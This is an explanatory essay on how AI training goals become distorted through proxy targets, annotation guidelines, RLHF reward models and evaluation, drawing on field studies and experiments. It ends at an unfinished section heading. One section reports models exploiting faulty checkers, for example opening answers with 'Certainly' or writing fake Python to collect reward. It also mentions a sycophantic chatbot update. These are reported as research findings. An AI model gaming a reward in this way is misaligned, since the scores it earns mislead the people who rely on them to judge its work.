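# Where AI Systems' Goals Get Distorted: Evidence from Field Studies of Data Labeling, Model Building and Evaluation

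## How a model gets its goal, and how researchers study the people who set it

Unlike ordinary software, which follows written rules, a machine-learning model gets its behavior from examples and scores. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise or lower some measured quantity. The makers' goal is rarely a quantity that an algorithm can work on directly. They might want fewer people harassed off a website, or a chatbot that gives sound advice. So they choose a measurable substitute, called a proxy, and training pushes the model toward it.

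AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Research in this field often starts with a finished proxy, the thing a model's makers measure in place of what they want, and studies what models do with it. Other researchers have studied the people who make the proxy. They have sat in annotation offices, interviewed engineers and collected accounts from annotators, whom companies pay to label data or to write, rate and rank a model's answers. Their work provides evidence about the step at which the proxy came to differ from what the makers wanted, and whose decision caused it, which tests of the finished model cannot settle.

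### From purpose to release

A company that runs a discussion site might want fewer members to leave because of abuse. This example is invented, but it follows the usual steps.

| Step | In the example | Who usually does it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Fewer members leave because of abuse | Executives and product managers |
| Target variable: what the model will predict | Whether a comment is "toxic" | Product managers and data scientists |
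| Guidelines: written labeling instructions | Insults and threats count; swearing alone does not | The client (the company commissioning the labels), often with the annotation firm's managers |
| Labels | "Toxic" or "not toxic" on 50,000 comments | Annotators, with reviewers who correct them |
| Combined label | The answer that two of three annotators gave | Annotation managers or engineers, by a fixed rule |
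| Training loss or reward signal | A penalty for each wrong prediction | Machine-learning engineers |
| Metric | Share of fresh comments the model gets right | Engineers or an evaluation team |
| Release decision | Switch it on if it beats the old filter | Product managers and executives |

Suppose members mostly leave after weeks of being treated with polite contempt. Annotators can follow these guidelines exactly, engineers can train the filter without a bug, and the metric can reach 97%, while people keep leaving. The entry point, the step where what people ask for or measure stops matching what they wanted, is in the guidelines. People working on the later steps in the table could not find it from the numbers they see.

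*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) uses social scientists' theory of how a concept becomes a measurement to describe labeling. A team defines the concept, builds an instrument for it, applies the instrument to each item, and then checks whether the results are reliable (a repeat would give the same label) and valid (the label captures the concept). Nine of the ten researchers interviewed for the paper had both managed annotation and done it themselves. Commercial projects often split those jobs between companies, so the person who knows the purpose of the labels may never speak to the person who has to label an unusual item.

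In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the stage after a model's initial training as highly labor-intensive. They also note that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop and evaluate most of the advanced models.

### Two ways of training

Supervised learning is the simpler case:

1. Annotators give each example a label.
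2. The model predicts a label for the example.
3. A formula, the loss, converts the gap between prediction and label into a number. Worse predictions give higher numbers.
4. The training algorithm changes the weights slightly to lower the loss, then moves on to more examples.
5. Engineers measure the model on labeled examples that they kept out of training.

Engineers call the labels they treat as correct "ground truth", which makes the labels sound more certain than they are. Harvey and colleagues point out that a team would not need annotation if it already had the truth for every item.

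Chatbots need a different method, because no single answer to "How do I tell my sister I'm moving out?" is the correct label. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses comparisons. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps:

1. Annotators rank several possible answers by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. Where more than one annotator ranked the same answers, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority.
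3. The developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any answer, including answers that no person has read.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot's weights so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model.

In the common version of step 3, the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the choices that annotators made. The reward signal is therefore a prediction of what people will prefer. People may prefer answers that are not good for the user, and the model may also predict their preferences incorrectly.

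Variants drop some of these parts. Direct preference optimization trains the chatbot on the rankings without a separate reward model. For mathematics and code, developers often replace the rater with a program, a method known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The program compares the final answer with a key or runs the code against tests, but someone still has to write the key and the tests.

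Every RLHF project must decide whom to hire as annotators, what to ask them and how to word it, and how to check and combine their answers. Coyne finds that developers' technical reports often justify these choices only in part or not at all.

### What misspecification means

Misspecification is a mismatch between what the makers of a system want and the objective or measure they use to train or judge it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) defines the training case formally. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to fail once people make it a target.) If *G* scores any possible model by how well it satisfies the developer's intent, and *M* scores it by the training objective, then misspecification is *M* ≠ *G*. The paper calls this inequality inevitable, which is probably right but not very informative, since two functions can differ in ways that never matter. A useful account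 would explain why some differences ruin a system and others don't.

A model's goal depends partly on what raters reward. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) observe that reward functions mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. A rater who cares about truth may favor answers with citations because citations usually accompany true answers, and a model can learn to add citations whether or not its answer is true. Marklund and colleagues construct a simple example in which even a slight mixture of the two causes severe failure. The example shows that this can happen, but not how often it does.

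The other part is the kind of error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) defines the proxy reward as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value of an answer and *X* is the error. A small calculation shows why the behavior of *X* matters more than its average size.

If a checker should score correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0, but flips one score in five at random, correct answers will average 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6, so the model learns more slowly, but correct answers still score higher on average. In general, the gap is 1 minus the rate of wrongly accepted answers minus the rate of wrongly rejected ones. It reaches zero when the checker flips half its scores at random.

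Suppose a different checker makes no random mistakes but accepts any answer that opens with the word "Certainly". The model is right half the time and opens 2 answers in 100 that way, whether they are right or wrong. The checker therefore misjudges only 1 answer in 100, a twentieth of the other checker's error rate. Yet answers with the word get an average reward of 1.0 and answers without it get 0.5, so training makes the model use the word more often. Once every answer opens with it, every answer gets a reward of 1, and the reward no longer favors correct arithmetic. The recorded score is then perfect, even though the model may still be right only about half the time.

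In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a correct checker into which they inserted faults. Moderate random flips in the checker's verdicts delayed learning but left final performance about the same. Rejecting correct answers in one particular format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format. Accepting wrong answers did more damage. With "Certainly" as the trigger for acceptance, accuracy rose and then stalled. With "python", accuracy collapsed as the model began writing Python-like code that nothing executed, followed by an arbitrary number as the output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports accuracy of 85.6% with a clean checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

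Their survey of 58 studies finds the same pattern more widely, but also finds exceptions to the rule of thumb that random error averages out. One model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions still scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without flips, while another collapsed when 30% were flipped.

Many errors are less crude than a magic word, and developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that with this penalty, optimizing the proxy improves true value if errors are unrelated to true value and very large ones are vanishingly rare. When errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge ones are rare but not vanishingly so, a model can reach any proxy score even with the penalty, while its true value stays about where it began.

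The experiments with inserted faults used automatic checkers, so their numbers do not transfer to human raters, but the logic does. An annotator who misclicks at the end of a shift adds random error, whereas a pool of annotators who all like confident prose adds an error that the model can increase by sounding confident. Inter-annotator agreement, the usual quality check, measures how often annotators working separately give an item the same label, so it would look excellent even though the annotators' shared preference was distorting the labels.

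### Two neighboring problems

Label noise is random deviation from the right label, caused by slips, lapses and guesses. If every annotator applied the guidelines perfectly, the noise would disappear, but misspecification, a fault in the guidelines themselves, would remain. Bad labels in real datasets are harder to sort. Harvey and colleagues trace them to error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity. These causes can look alike in a spreadsheet but need different remedies; replacing the annotators, for example, will not fix an ambiguous instruction.

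A model can also learn the wrong goal from a correct signal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives several examples in deep-learning systems. In a standard example, repeated in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), developers want a game-playing agent to collect a coin. During training, the coin is nearly always at the end of the level, so the agent learns to go to the end and still goes there when the coin is somewhere else.

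Papers disagree about where misspecification ends and misgeneralization begins. *Superintelligent Agents* attributes misspecification largely to underspecification, a statement of the goal that leaves cases open. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats underspecification as the cause of misgeneralization instead. A workable test is to ask how the training signal would have scored the bad behavior. The agent that misses the coin would have earned nothing for it, so the signal was sound and the failure is misgeneralization. If a chatbot flatters users and the reward model scores flattery highly, the signal is at fault and the failure is misspecification. The test can't be applied when nobody knows how annotators would have rated the new situation, and a single system can have both faults.

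### How researchers learn what happened

Participant observation means spending days or weeks in a workplace, watching or joining in, and keeping notes. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang did this at two annotation companies under non-disclosure agreements. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) draws on two annotation centers whose parent company helped set up the study. Observers notice habits that nobody would think to mention, but they can study only the firms that let them in.

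Interviews reach more people in more companies than observation does. *Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022) compares interviews with 25 annotators in India to interviews with 10 industry experts and 12 machine-learning practitioners. But *Teaching and Learning Ethnography for Software Engineering Contexts* (2024), a methods chapter, describes what people say in interviews as "partial and rationalised" and recommends capturing work as it happens.

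Many studies loosely called ethnographies of AI are interview studies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical papers on responsible-AI work in industry. Of these, 106 used interviews and three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher questions people while they work. The review excludes studies of crowdworkers alone, so the proportions for annotation research may differ. When a paper describes what teams do, it is worth checking whether the researchers observed the work or only heard about it in interviews.

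Workers also write about their own jobs. In autoethnography, the scholarly form, researchers analyze their own experience of a workplace they belong to. Lee, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Making AI Functional with Workarounds*, used field notes and old emails to reconstruct a university AI project. The paper presents its account of a manager's motives as one participant's perception. Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, supported 25 data workers in investigating their own workplaces, and required recruits to have some prior involvement in organizing. This requirement helped workers handle the risks of speaking, but it also makes the group a poor guide to what the average annotator thinks. Less formal testimony includes The Spinoff's *I spent 18 months training generative AI* (2025), by a former gig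 worker.

Journalists can reach workers whose employers would never let a researcher in. The Guardian spoke to ten of Google's AI raters for a September 2025 report, which *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes. One rater said that her time limit per task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15 and that she had begun to doubt the quality of her work. Her account is good evidence of the pressure she worked under, but it cannot establish that any particular answer from Google's Gemini model got worse.

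Companies sometimes explain their own failures, as OpenAI did in 2025 after an update made ChatGPT sycophantic. They choose what to disclose in these accounts, but they can draw on their own training records.

| Evidence | For a claim about what people did | For a claim about what caused a model's behavior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participant observation | Strong for the site and period observed | Weak: the observer rarely sees the training |
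| Interviews | Moderate; stronger when people in different roles agree | Weak: an informed guess by those involved |
| A worker's own account | Strong on that person's tasks, weak on how typical they are | Very weak: annotators often don't know which product they are working on |
| Journalism | Moderate; stronger with documents or several independent witnesses | Weak without internal records |
| A company's own account | Moderate, and selective | Potentially the strongest, though outsiders can seldom check it |

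The right-hand column is weak because researchers can only show that a rushed rating or a vague guideline changed a model by training the model with and without it and comparing the results. Egashira and colleagues could do this because they inserted the faults themselves, but that also means their experiment is not evidence of what happens in an annotation office. For a commercial chatbot, usually only the developer has the data and computing power to run the comparison.

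## Choosing what the model will predict

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) uses a hiring example to show how a purpose becomes a target variable, the quantity a model predicts. An employer who wants software to find good salespeople must define "good" by something a computer can look up. Charm might matter a great deal, but it is hard to measure, while sales figures are easy to track. So the employer asks for a model that predicts how much each applicant will sell.

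Handbooks put the choice of what to predict at the start of a project. In CRISP-DM, the most widely adopted guide to data mining, analysts learn what the business wants and then turn that into a question that data can answer. The guide includes very little on how to do this. Passi and Barocas followed a team that changed its target variable more than once as it found out what data it had.

### From better leads to a credit score

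For six months in 2017, one of the two researchers worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company, which they call DataVector. Their material includes more than 50 interviews and over 400 pages of field notes. The project they describe belonged to CarCorp, a DataVector subsidiary that collects the details of people who want a car loan but have bad credit or little credit history. Car dealers buy these details, known as leads, and contact the people themselves.

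CarCorp's project manager, Brian (all the names are pseudonyms), wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them. By the end, the data scientists were trying to predict whether a person's credit score was above 500. They got there through a chain of proxies, in which each measure stood in for the one before it:

keep dealers as customers → better leads → leads a dealer can finance → leads a dealer would approve, judging by past decisions → leads with a credit score above 500

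CarCorp had no agreed definition of a good lead. Some people looked at the potential buyer's salary, while others asked whether the dealer had the right car in stock. Everyone agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, and the business team narrowed this to whether the person could buy or finance a car. In practice, the test became whether the person could get financing. This settled the disagreement but left out part of what dealers care about, because someone who qualifies for a loan may still not buy, especially if another dealer has the car they want.

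Each dealer also had its own process for approving financing, so a person one dealer turned away might get a loan from another. CarCorp therefore redefined a good lead as one that a particular dealer could finance, so the task became matching people with dealers. The natural training data was each dealer's past decisions. But those decisions reflect any prejudices the dealers had, and a model trained on them would send each dealer more of the customers it already favored.

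CarCorp had little of the data it needed for matching. It had processed close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers reported which ones they had approved, because they gained little by doing so. The data scientists said matching was impossible without this information and told the business team to invest in collecting it. Meanwhile, both teams looked for a substitute in the data they already had.

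Credit scores were the obvious candidate. Dealers rely on them heavily, and adding them had already improved CarCorp's predictions of who could get financing. But the company had scores for only about a tenth of its leads. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US law, it could not get a person's exact score from a credit bureau without explicit consent, and people have no reason to give that consent to a company that doesn't lend. The scores it did have came from affiliates and lending agencies as approximate ranges, some based on self-reported information. CarCorp now planned to use machine learning to predict scores for the other 90%. A person has the same credit score whichever dealer looks at it, so the model could no longer account for the differences between dealers that had led CarCorp to try matching.

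Then the score ranges turned out to overlap. One supplier might use 476–525 where another used 451–500 and 501–550, so Alex, the data scientist, could not treat them as categories. The business analysts suggested considering only whether a score was above 500, because market research and some word-of-mouth wisdom indicated that this greatly improved a person's chances of approval. Alex could then put 376–425 and 401–450 in the same group and ignore the overlap. This saved work but discarded most of the information in a score. A person at 505 now counted the same as a person at 590, and a person at 490 was a bad lead even if dealers had financed similar people before.

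It didn't fully solve the problem, either. Many leads were in the 476–525 range, and the cutoff was in the middle of it, so Alex could not tell which side they belonged on. He tried many ways to separate them, and his best models did slightly better than a coin flip. Free tax data by zip code did not help. The credit bureau Experian sold more detailed data, but Alex could not know whether it would help until the company bought it, and the company didn't. Two months later the project stopped.

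A remark by Ron, a business analyst, suggests why the plan was always likely to fail. He said that two people with the same age, income and housing payment could have "wildly different credit scores". CarCorp wanted the scores because they contained information that its other data lacked, but Alex was trying to predict the scores from that other data. If Ron was right, much of the information the model needed wasn't in that data.

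Ron explained the failure by saying that people have one main reason for good credit but thousands of reasons for bad credit, such as a divorce or a gambling problem, which CarCorp could not see. He thought a model could tell a score of 750 from a score of 450, but could not sort people who nearly all had low scores. This is a sensible account of why it is hard to predict who scores above 500, but Passi and Barocas point out that it explains the failure in terms of the final proxy. Brian had asked for leads that would keep dealers loyal, and the model's failure did not show whether CarCorp could have provided them another way, such as by sending people to dealers who had the car they wanted.

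The quotations from Brian and Ron come from interviews in November 2017, after the project had stopped, so their account of the early stages may be neater than the discussions were. The evidence on Alex's difficulties is better because the researcher took notes in June, while Alex was working on them. Passi and Barocas chose this project because it was an unusually clear example of reformulation, although they saw similar dynamics in several other projects.

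The team never openly debated which version of the problem was fairer to borrowers. Matching would have given most people a chance with some dealer, while the cutoff would have hidden everyone scoring below 500. But the cutoff might also have led dealers to consider people they had previously passed over. Passi and Barocas don't say which version was fairer, because the answer depends on whether one cares more about access to loans or about correcting dealers' biases.

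Some of this is not misspecification, because the system would be doing what its makers want. CarCorp wanted to keep dealers, so a model that kept them at borrowers' expense would have served the company's purpose. Colleges that use prediction to get the most from their financial aid are a similar case. In an example that Passi and Barocas quote, a college takes a $20,000 scholarship that could have covered one needy student and splits it among four wealthier ones, who will pay the rest of their tuition. The prediction may be exactly what the college asked for, in which case the objection is to the college's purpose.

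### When the wrong target is easy to predict

Everyone could see that CarCorp's final proxy had failed, because scores above 500 were hard to predict. If they had been easy to predict, the company might well have used the model, and the model's accuracy would not have shown how far the target had moved from the goal.

Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used algorithm that helped American health systems pick patients with complex needs for extra care. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost is easy to find in the records, and sick people tend to cost more, but people who have trouble getting care cost less than others who are equally sick. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected for extra care from 17.7% to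 46.5%.

*Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) cites the case as a failure of problem formulation, since cost reflects differences in income as well as in health. An ordinary accuracy test, which compares predicted costs with actual costs, would have missed the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues could find it because they also had records of how ill the patients were. The percentages apply to one algorithm, but they show how much can depend on the choice of a target that seems reasonable.

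### Why validity gives way

A target, like a label, has construct validity when it captures the concept it stands for. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, to learn how they weigh construct validity against other demands. Each described a past project and then worked through an invented one, choosing a target once before and once after seeing how well models could predict the options.

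Bricolage means making do with whatever is at hand. These data scientists mostly had to work with data collected for other purposes, whereas researchers in the image laboratory that the sociologist Florian Jaton observed commissioned new labels. The data scientists judged possible targets by five criteria: validity, simplicity, predictive performance, portability (whether the target would work in another school or hospital) and the resources required. When a target fell short, they had five ways of changing it.

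| Strategy | What the data scientist does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Piggybacking | Reuses a target from earlier work | Predicts whether students will average above 3.0 in college, because other admissions teams did |
| Composing | Combines several outcomes | Measures "work ethic" as the gap between a student's grades and the grades that test scores predict |
| Swapping | Replaces one outcome with another | Predicts kidney problems in diabetes instead of heart problems |
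| Bridging | Uses a cheap measure and checks it against a better one where both exist | Estimates reading ability from an early software lesson, then compares the estimates with test scores from a few schools |
| Refining | Adjusts the definition | Revises the definition of a pet's disease with a vet, 20 to 30 times |

Any of these can make a target better or worse. The "work ethic" measure is ingenious, but a student with high test scores could also have low grades because of a job after school or an illness in the family. The data scientist who designed it found that students whom the model rated poorly were more willing to copy homework, and that its predictions fit later records of who stayed in college and graduated. These findings make the measure a plausible predictor of trouble at college, which is not the same as a poor work ethic.

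In the diabetes project, the data scientist first chose a heart condition as the measure of health complications, but switched to kidney function because the heart condition was hard to predict. Kidney function was much closer to the blood measurements the model already had as inputs, so close that the model may have been repeating part of the outcome's definition instead of forecasting anything. The data scientist accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a new method, and said the concern would matter more in a clinic.

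Guerdan and colleagues found that people often had a firm minimum for predictive performance and a flexible one for validity. One participant used an AUROC of 0.7 to decide whether to continue a project. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Validity has no single score like this, so a team has to gather several kinds of evidence and argue about what they mean. With a cutoff of 0.7, a team would drop a target that scores 0.65, but it could keep one that doesn't quite match what it wants to measure while it adjusts something else. After a few rounds, the remaining targets will tend to be the predictable ones, even if nobody decided that validity mattered less.

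Suppose a hospital wants to know which patients need extra care, and has two possible yes-or-no targets.

| | Target A | Target B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often the target matches real need | 90% | 65% |
| How often the model predicts the target correctly | 70% | 95% |
| How often the model matches real need | 66% | 63.5% |

The model gets a patient's real need right when the target and the prediction are both right, or when both are wrong and the errors cancel out. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the probability of this is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 for A and 0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.635 for B, so A is slightly better at predicting real need. But the team can see only the middle row, where B leads by 25 points, because the hospital doesn't know patients' real needs and so can't measure the first row.

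Practitioners can also choose a simpler measure over a more valid one. One participant built a measure of student engagement that combined several outcomes. When it showed that a new product feature had not helped, the engineers and product managers questioned the measure. The participant went back to a single outcome that colleagues regarded as hard data, although the combined measure was probably more valid.

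To prevent this drift, some researchers would have teams settle the whole problem formulation before training a model, much as scientists register a hypothesis before an experiment. Guerdan and colleagues argue that this would stop data scientists from learning what their data can support, which they often discover only by trying. They instead propose that teams set a minimum standard for each criterion at the outset. This seems the better compromise because a team could still change its target, but could not quietly lower the standard for validity each time. Guerdan and colleagues saw signs of such lowering, which they call standard erosion, in several of the projects.

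### Whether faster tools make it worse

Coding assistants and automated model-building tools make it much quicker to try a new prediction target. This might help, since a team with time for only one or two attempts can easily miss the best option. It might also speed up teams' drift toward whatever is easiest to predict.

Guo and colleagues ran an experiment with 48 students in technical subjects who had all taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning. The data came from a survey about the effects of COVID-19 on college students. Participants did two tasks, choosing a target to represent harm to academic performance in one and harm to mental health in the other. They could use any of ten yes-or-no survey variables or join two of them with "or", which made 55 possible targets. For each target they tried, the software trained a model and showed its sensitivity, meaning the share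 of surveyed students with a "yes" on that target whom the model correctly identified.

Each participant used two of four versions of the software. One version gave no recommendations, a second ranked the targets by sensitivity, and a third ranked them by relevance to the goal. The fourth used both measures and put the targets that no other target beat on both at the top. A language model scored relevance by measuring how similar in meaning each target's description was to the goal's description.

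Participants who got no recommendations began with relevant targets and gradually moved toward predictable ones. Their final choices were more than one standard deviation less relevant than those of participants who saw relevance scores. A ranking by sensitivity led to similarly poor choices. Participants don't seem to have noticed, since they typically described their final choice as "moderately relevant" whichever version they used. The pattern was the same when the researchers measured relevance by participants' own comparisons of targets instead of the language model's scores.

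The experiment can't show that speed caused the drift, because all four versions were fast. Guo and colleagues suggest that people with slower tools might stick to relevant targets. CarCorp's team worked slowly and still drifted, though mainly because it lacked data. Guo and colleagues also chose the ten survey variables so that relevance and performance would conflict, and they acknowledge that experts might be less impressed by a high score than the students were.

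The finding about relevance scores is more useful because it means a fairly simple software change can affect what people choose. But a relevance score is also a proxy. A language model might well rate "health cost" as a good match for "health need" because the phrases are similar. Someone has to know how patients get care to see why cost isn't a good match for need.

### What gets lost between experts and developers

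Developers often have to get such knowledge from specialists, and much of it can be lost as it is passed along. *Who and What Drives Algorithm Development*, an ethnography of a medical-imaging start-up by people who worked there, describes how a team member, Tim, asked a radiologist, Don, how he recognized spiculation, a spiky outline that can be a sign of cancer. Don said he compared the nodule with others he had seen over years of experience. Tim then told his colleagues that they could detect nodules by the characteristics of their edges. The chief executive took this to mean that the company should hire radiologists to annotate images, while Tim thought radiologists would be most useful as consultants.

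Don had described a comparison with years of earlier cases, but the team reduced this to a feature it could label, edges. That may have been enough for a useful detector. Still, radiologists who only supply labels have little opportunity to say that the team is asking for the wrong ones.

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied an earlier version of this problem in the 1980s and 1990s, among the builders of expert systems. These programs followed hand-written rules instead of learning from examples, and their builders got the rules by interviewing specialists. Forsythe and Buchanan (1989), in *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems*, reported pitfalls in how builders conducted the interviews and how they thought about knowledge. Roy, in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, summarizes Forsythe's criticisms that builders relied on what experts said without watching them work, and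 that most systems used a single expert to represent a whole field. The systems were therefore likely to leave out skills that the expert used without thinking.

Roy agrees that much was left out but blames the technology more. Builders had to express everything as formal rules, so they came to think of knowledge as something that fits into rules. Both explanations could apply to machine learning, where a target variable can capture even fewer of an expert's caveats than a rule can.

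Sometimes the developers already had the relevant knowledge and did not use it. Forsythe observed a team building a system to explain migraine to patients. According to Ferguson, in *Necessary Reading* (2002), the team included two doctors from a migraine clinic but no nurses, although the nurses saw more of the patients and had more experience teaching them. Four other members of the team had migraines themselves. They told Forsythe in private about their pain and fear, and about how little medicine had helped them, but in meetings they spoke only as professionals and let the doctors, neither of whom had migraines, speak for patients. Forsythe had also learned, Ferguson writes, that patients worried most about whether an attack could kill them. Most had never asked, and their doctors, who knew that migraines aren't fatal, considered the question trivial.

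*When the Machine Meets the Expert* describes a more hopeful case. Van den Broek and colleagues spent two years studying the development of a hiring system at a large international organization. The developers planned to exclude the experts from the process because they expected the data to produce better insights than people could. As they worked, both groups began to question how they knew what they knew, and the developers alternated between excluding the experts' knowledge and including it. They eventually combined machine learning with the experts' knowledge. The study shows that a team can recover expertise it had planned to do without, at least when developers and experts stay in contact for long enough, though an ethnography can't establish that the combination picked better employees.

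### When a workable proxy is good enough

Data scientists can reasonably answer much of this criticism by pointing out that need, quality and work ethic never appear directly in a database, so a team that rejects every imperfect proxy will never build anything. Passi and Barocas largely agree. They think translations from goals to data problems are always imperfect and partial, but can still give people useful ways to deal with complex problems.

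A target is also more useful if a model can predict it reliably. Guo and colleagues give the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors would most like a warning 12 hours before it begins, but there may be too few signs by then to predict it reliably. A model that gives a dependable warning three or six hours ahead could help more patients, although its target is further from what the doctors wanted. The same can happen in the invented hospital. If target B matched real need 80% of the time instead of 65%, its model would be right about 77% of the time, compared with 66% for A's model. B's model overtakes A's once B matches real need in roughly 68% of cases.

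It is hard to know which side of that line a project is on. The data scientist on the reading-ability project in the table of strategies had a partial answer. They could compare the proxy with real test scores from a small number of schools, and they used the proxy only to judge whether changes to the software's text had helped struggling readers. A mistake might have meant keeping a worse version of a lesson. They said that university admissions would call for a stricter standard. I would put the health-cost algorithm at the other extreme because its errors fell heavily on one group of patients and affected who got extra care.

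The defense is also based on the false assumption that CarCorp's only alternative was to have no model. The company's own data scientists had recommended collecting dealers' decisions and then going back to matching. That would have taken time, and dealers would have had little reason to cooperate, but it would have brought the target closer to what the company wanted.

Dropping a project is sometimes the right decision. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who was building a model to flag clinic patients at risk of celiac disease. The model predicted test results with good accuracy, but the data scientist then realized that doctors had ordered the test only for people who already looked sick, while the clinic planned to use the model on everyone. The team looked for a way around this, found none and dropped the project. The data scientist only later came across case-control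 methods, biostatistical techniques that suited the team's data.

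## Writing the categories and instructions for annotators

CarCorp could get credit scores for some of its leads, but no database records whether a comment is hateful or how serious a dent is. A team that wants to predict such things has to write guidelines for judging them and pay annotators, who apply those guidelines thousands of times.

### From a business wish to a labeling rule

*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) quotes Dean, an engineer at a German computer vision company, on where guidelines come from. His team translates clients' business requirements into the labels it needs. He defined noise as "what doesn't fit your guidelines."

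At the Argentine annotation firm in the same study, a manager passes the client's instructions document to a project manager, who puts together a team and meets with them to explain the task. A quality analyst said the firm uses these meetings to check that everyone thinks the same way. Reviewers then check the labels. When they find inconsistencies, they go back to the instructions or to the client, who may revise the instructions. The firm's largest client, an e-commerce corporation, drafts its instructions together with the firm's managers. Annotators on crowdsourcing platforms, which hand out small tasks online, usually get only the document.

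Some teams need specialists, rather than outside annotators, to apply the labels. *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels* (Muller et al., 2021) studied such teams and found three patterns in how they design ground truth: principled, iterative and improvisational. Roughly, these mean settling the categories in advance, revising them as the team learns, or making them up as cases arise. Each approach has a likely way of going wrong, which is easiest to see in an example such as labeling photographs of damaged cars.

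A team that takes its categories from a repair manual may find that the manual has no entry for mud that looks like a scratch. If the categories can't change, annotators will put the mud in one that doesn't fit, and they may even all choose the same one. A team that revises its categories can fix this, but its earlier labels still follow the old rule. If it changes the rule after labeling 4,000 of 10,000 photographs, and the change affects one photograph in twenty, about 200 finished labels will be wrong unless someone corrects them. A team that improvises can decide how to label the mud when it comes up, but if nobody writes down the decision, the next annotator may decide differently.

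A team may still be working out what problem it is solving when it starts labeling. Jaton (2017), in *We get the algorithms of our ground truths*, followed a group of scientists designing an algorithm for saliency detection, which means picking out the parts of an image that attract a viewer's attention. He found that they arrived at a provisional version of the problem slowly and collectively, drawing on their habits, skills and values. They defined what the algorithm had to do by building the database of labeled images.

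Labels can define the problem an algorithm has to solve, even when what people look at in a picture stays the same. For example, annotators might be asked to mark what draws people's attention in a photograph of a dog on a beach. If they draw a rectangle around the dog, an algorithm that returns the same rectangle is counted as perfect, although it has also selected some sand. If they trace the dog's outline instead, that algorithm is wrong at every corner, and the researchers have to work on finding edges. If a child is standing next to the dog and annotators may mark only one object, half of what people look at is counted as an error.

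Jaton also spent 30 months embedded with AI teams, and in his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, he calls ground-truth datasets "limited and arbitrary". They do seem limited, but they need not be arbitrary. Rectangles, for example, work well for some products, and a team can find out whether they suit its own by asking what the product is for.

### Following a rule into its edge cases

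The journalist Josh Dzieza took annotation jobs for *AI Is a Lot of Work* (2023). One job was to label clothing in photographs. The basic rule was to label real items that real people could wear or were meant to wear. The client's answers to particular cases were hard to predict, even though the rule seemed clear.

| What is in the picture | What the basic rule suggests | What the client wanted |
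| --- | --- | --- |
| A photograph of clothes | Leave it out: nobody can wear a photograph | Label it |
| Clothes reflected in a mirror | Unclear | Label them |
| Shoes and flippers | Label both | Shoes only |
| Leggings and tights | Label both | Leggings only |
| A towel that someone is wearing | Label it, perhaps | Leave it out |
| Costumes and armor | Label both | Costumes only |

The client had clarified the instructions so often that they ran to 43 printed pages. Each addition probably settled a real question, but no reading of the original rule produces all of these answers. An annotator might guess that the client is interested in ordinary fashion, which would explain why flippers and towels are excluded, but then tights should count. An annotator who knew the client's purpose could make a reasonable decision about a bathrobe without needing the instructions to mention it.

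A revision can also create new gaps. In one of the road-scene tasks that Miceli and Posada collected, the client first told annotators to label people sitting on the ground, a bench or a ledge "pedestrian". An update then introduced the label "pedestrian lying down" for people lying on benches and for people lying or sitting on the ground. Annotators now had to label someone sitting on the ground as lying down, while someone sitting on a bench apparently kept the old label. Neither version covered someone lying on a ledge.

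Miceli and Posada point out that the client had at first overlooked people who lie or sleep in the street. Confusing seated people with people lying down is harmless if engineers later merge the two labels into a single category for people, but if they use the labels to predict who might step into the road, they will teach the model that some seated people are lying down. The annotators can't know how the engineers will use the labels, and the engineers may never see the bench and the ledge.

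### Three projects in Buenos Aires and Sofia

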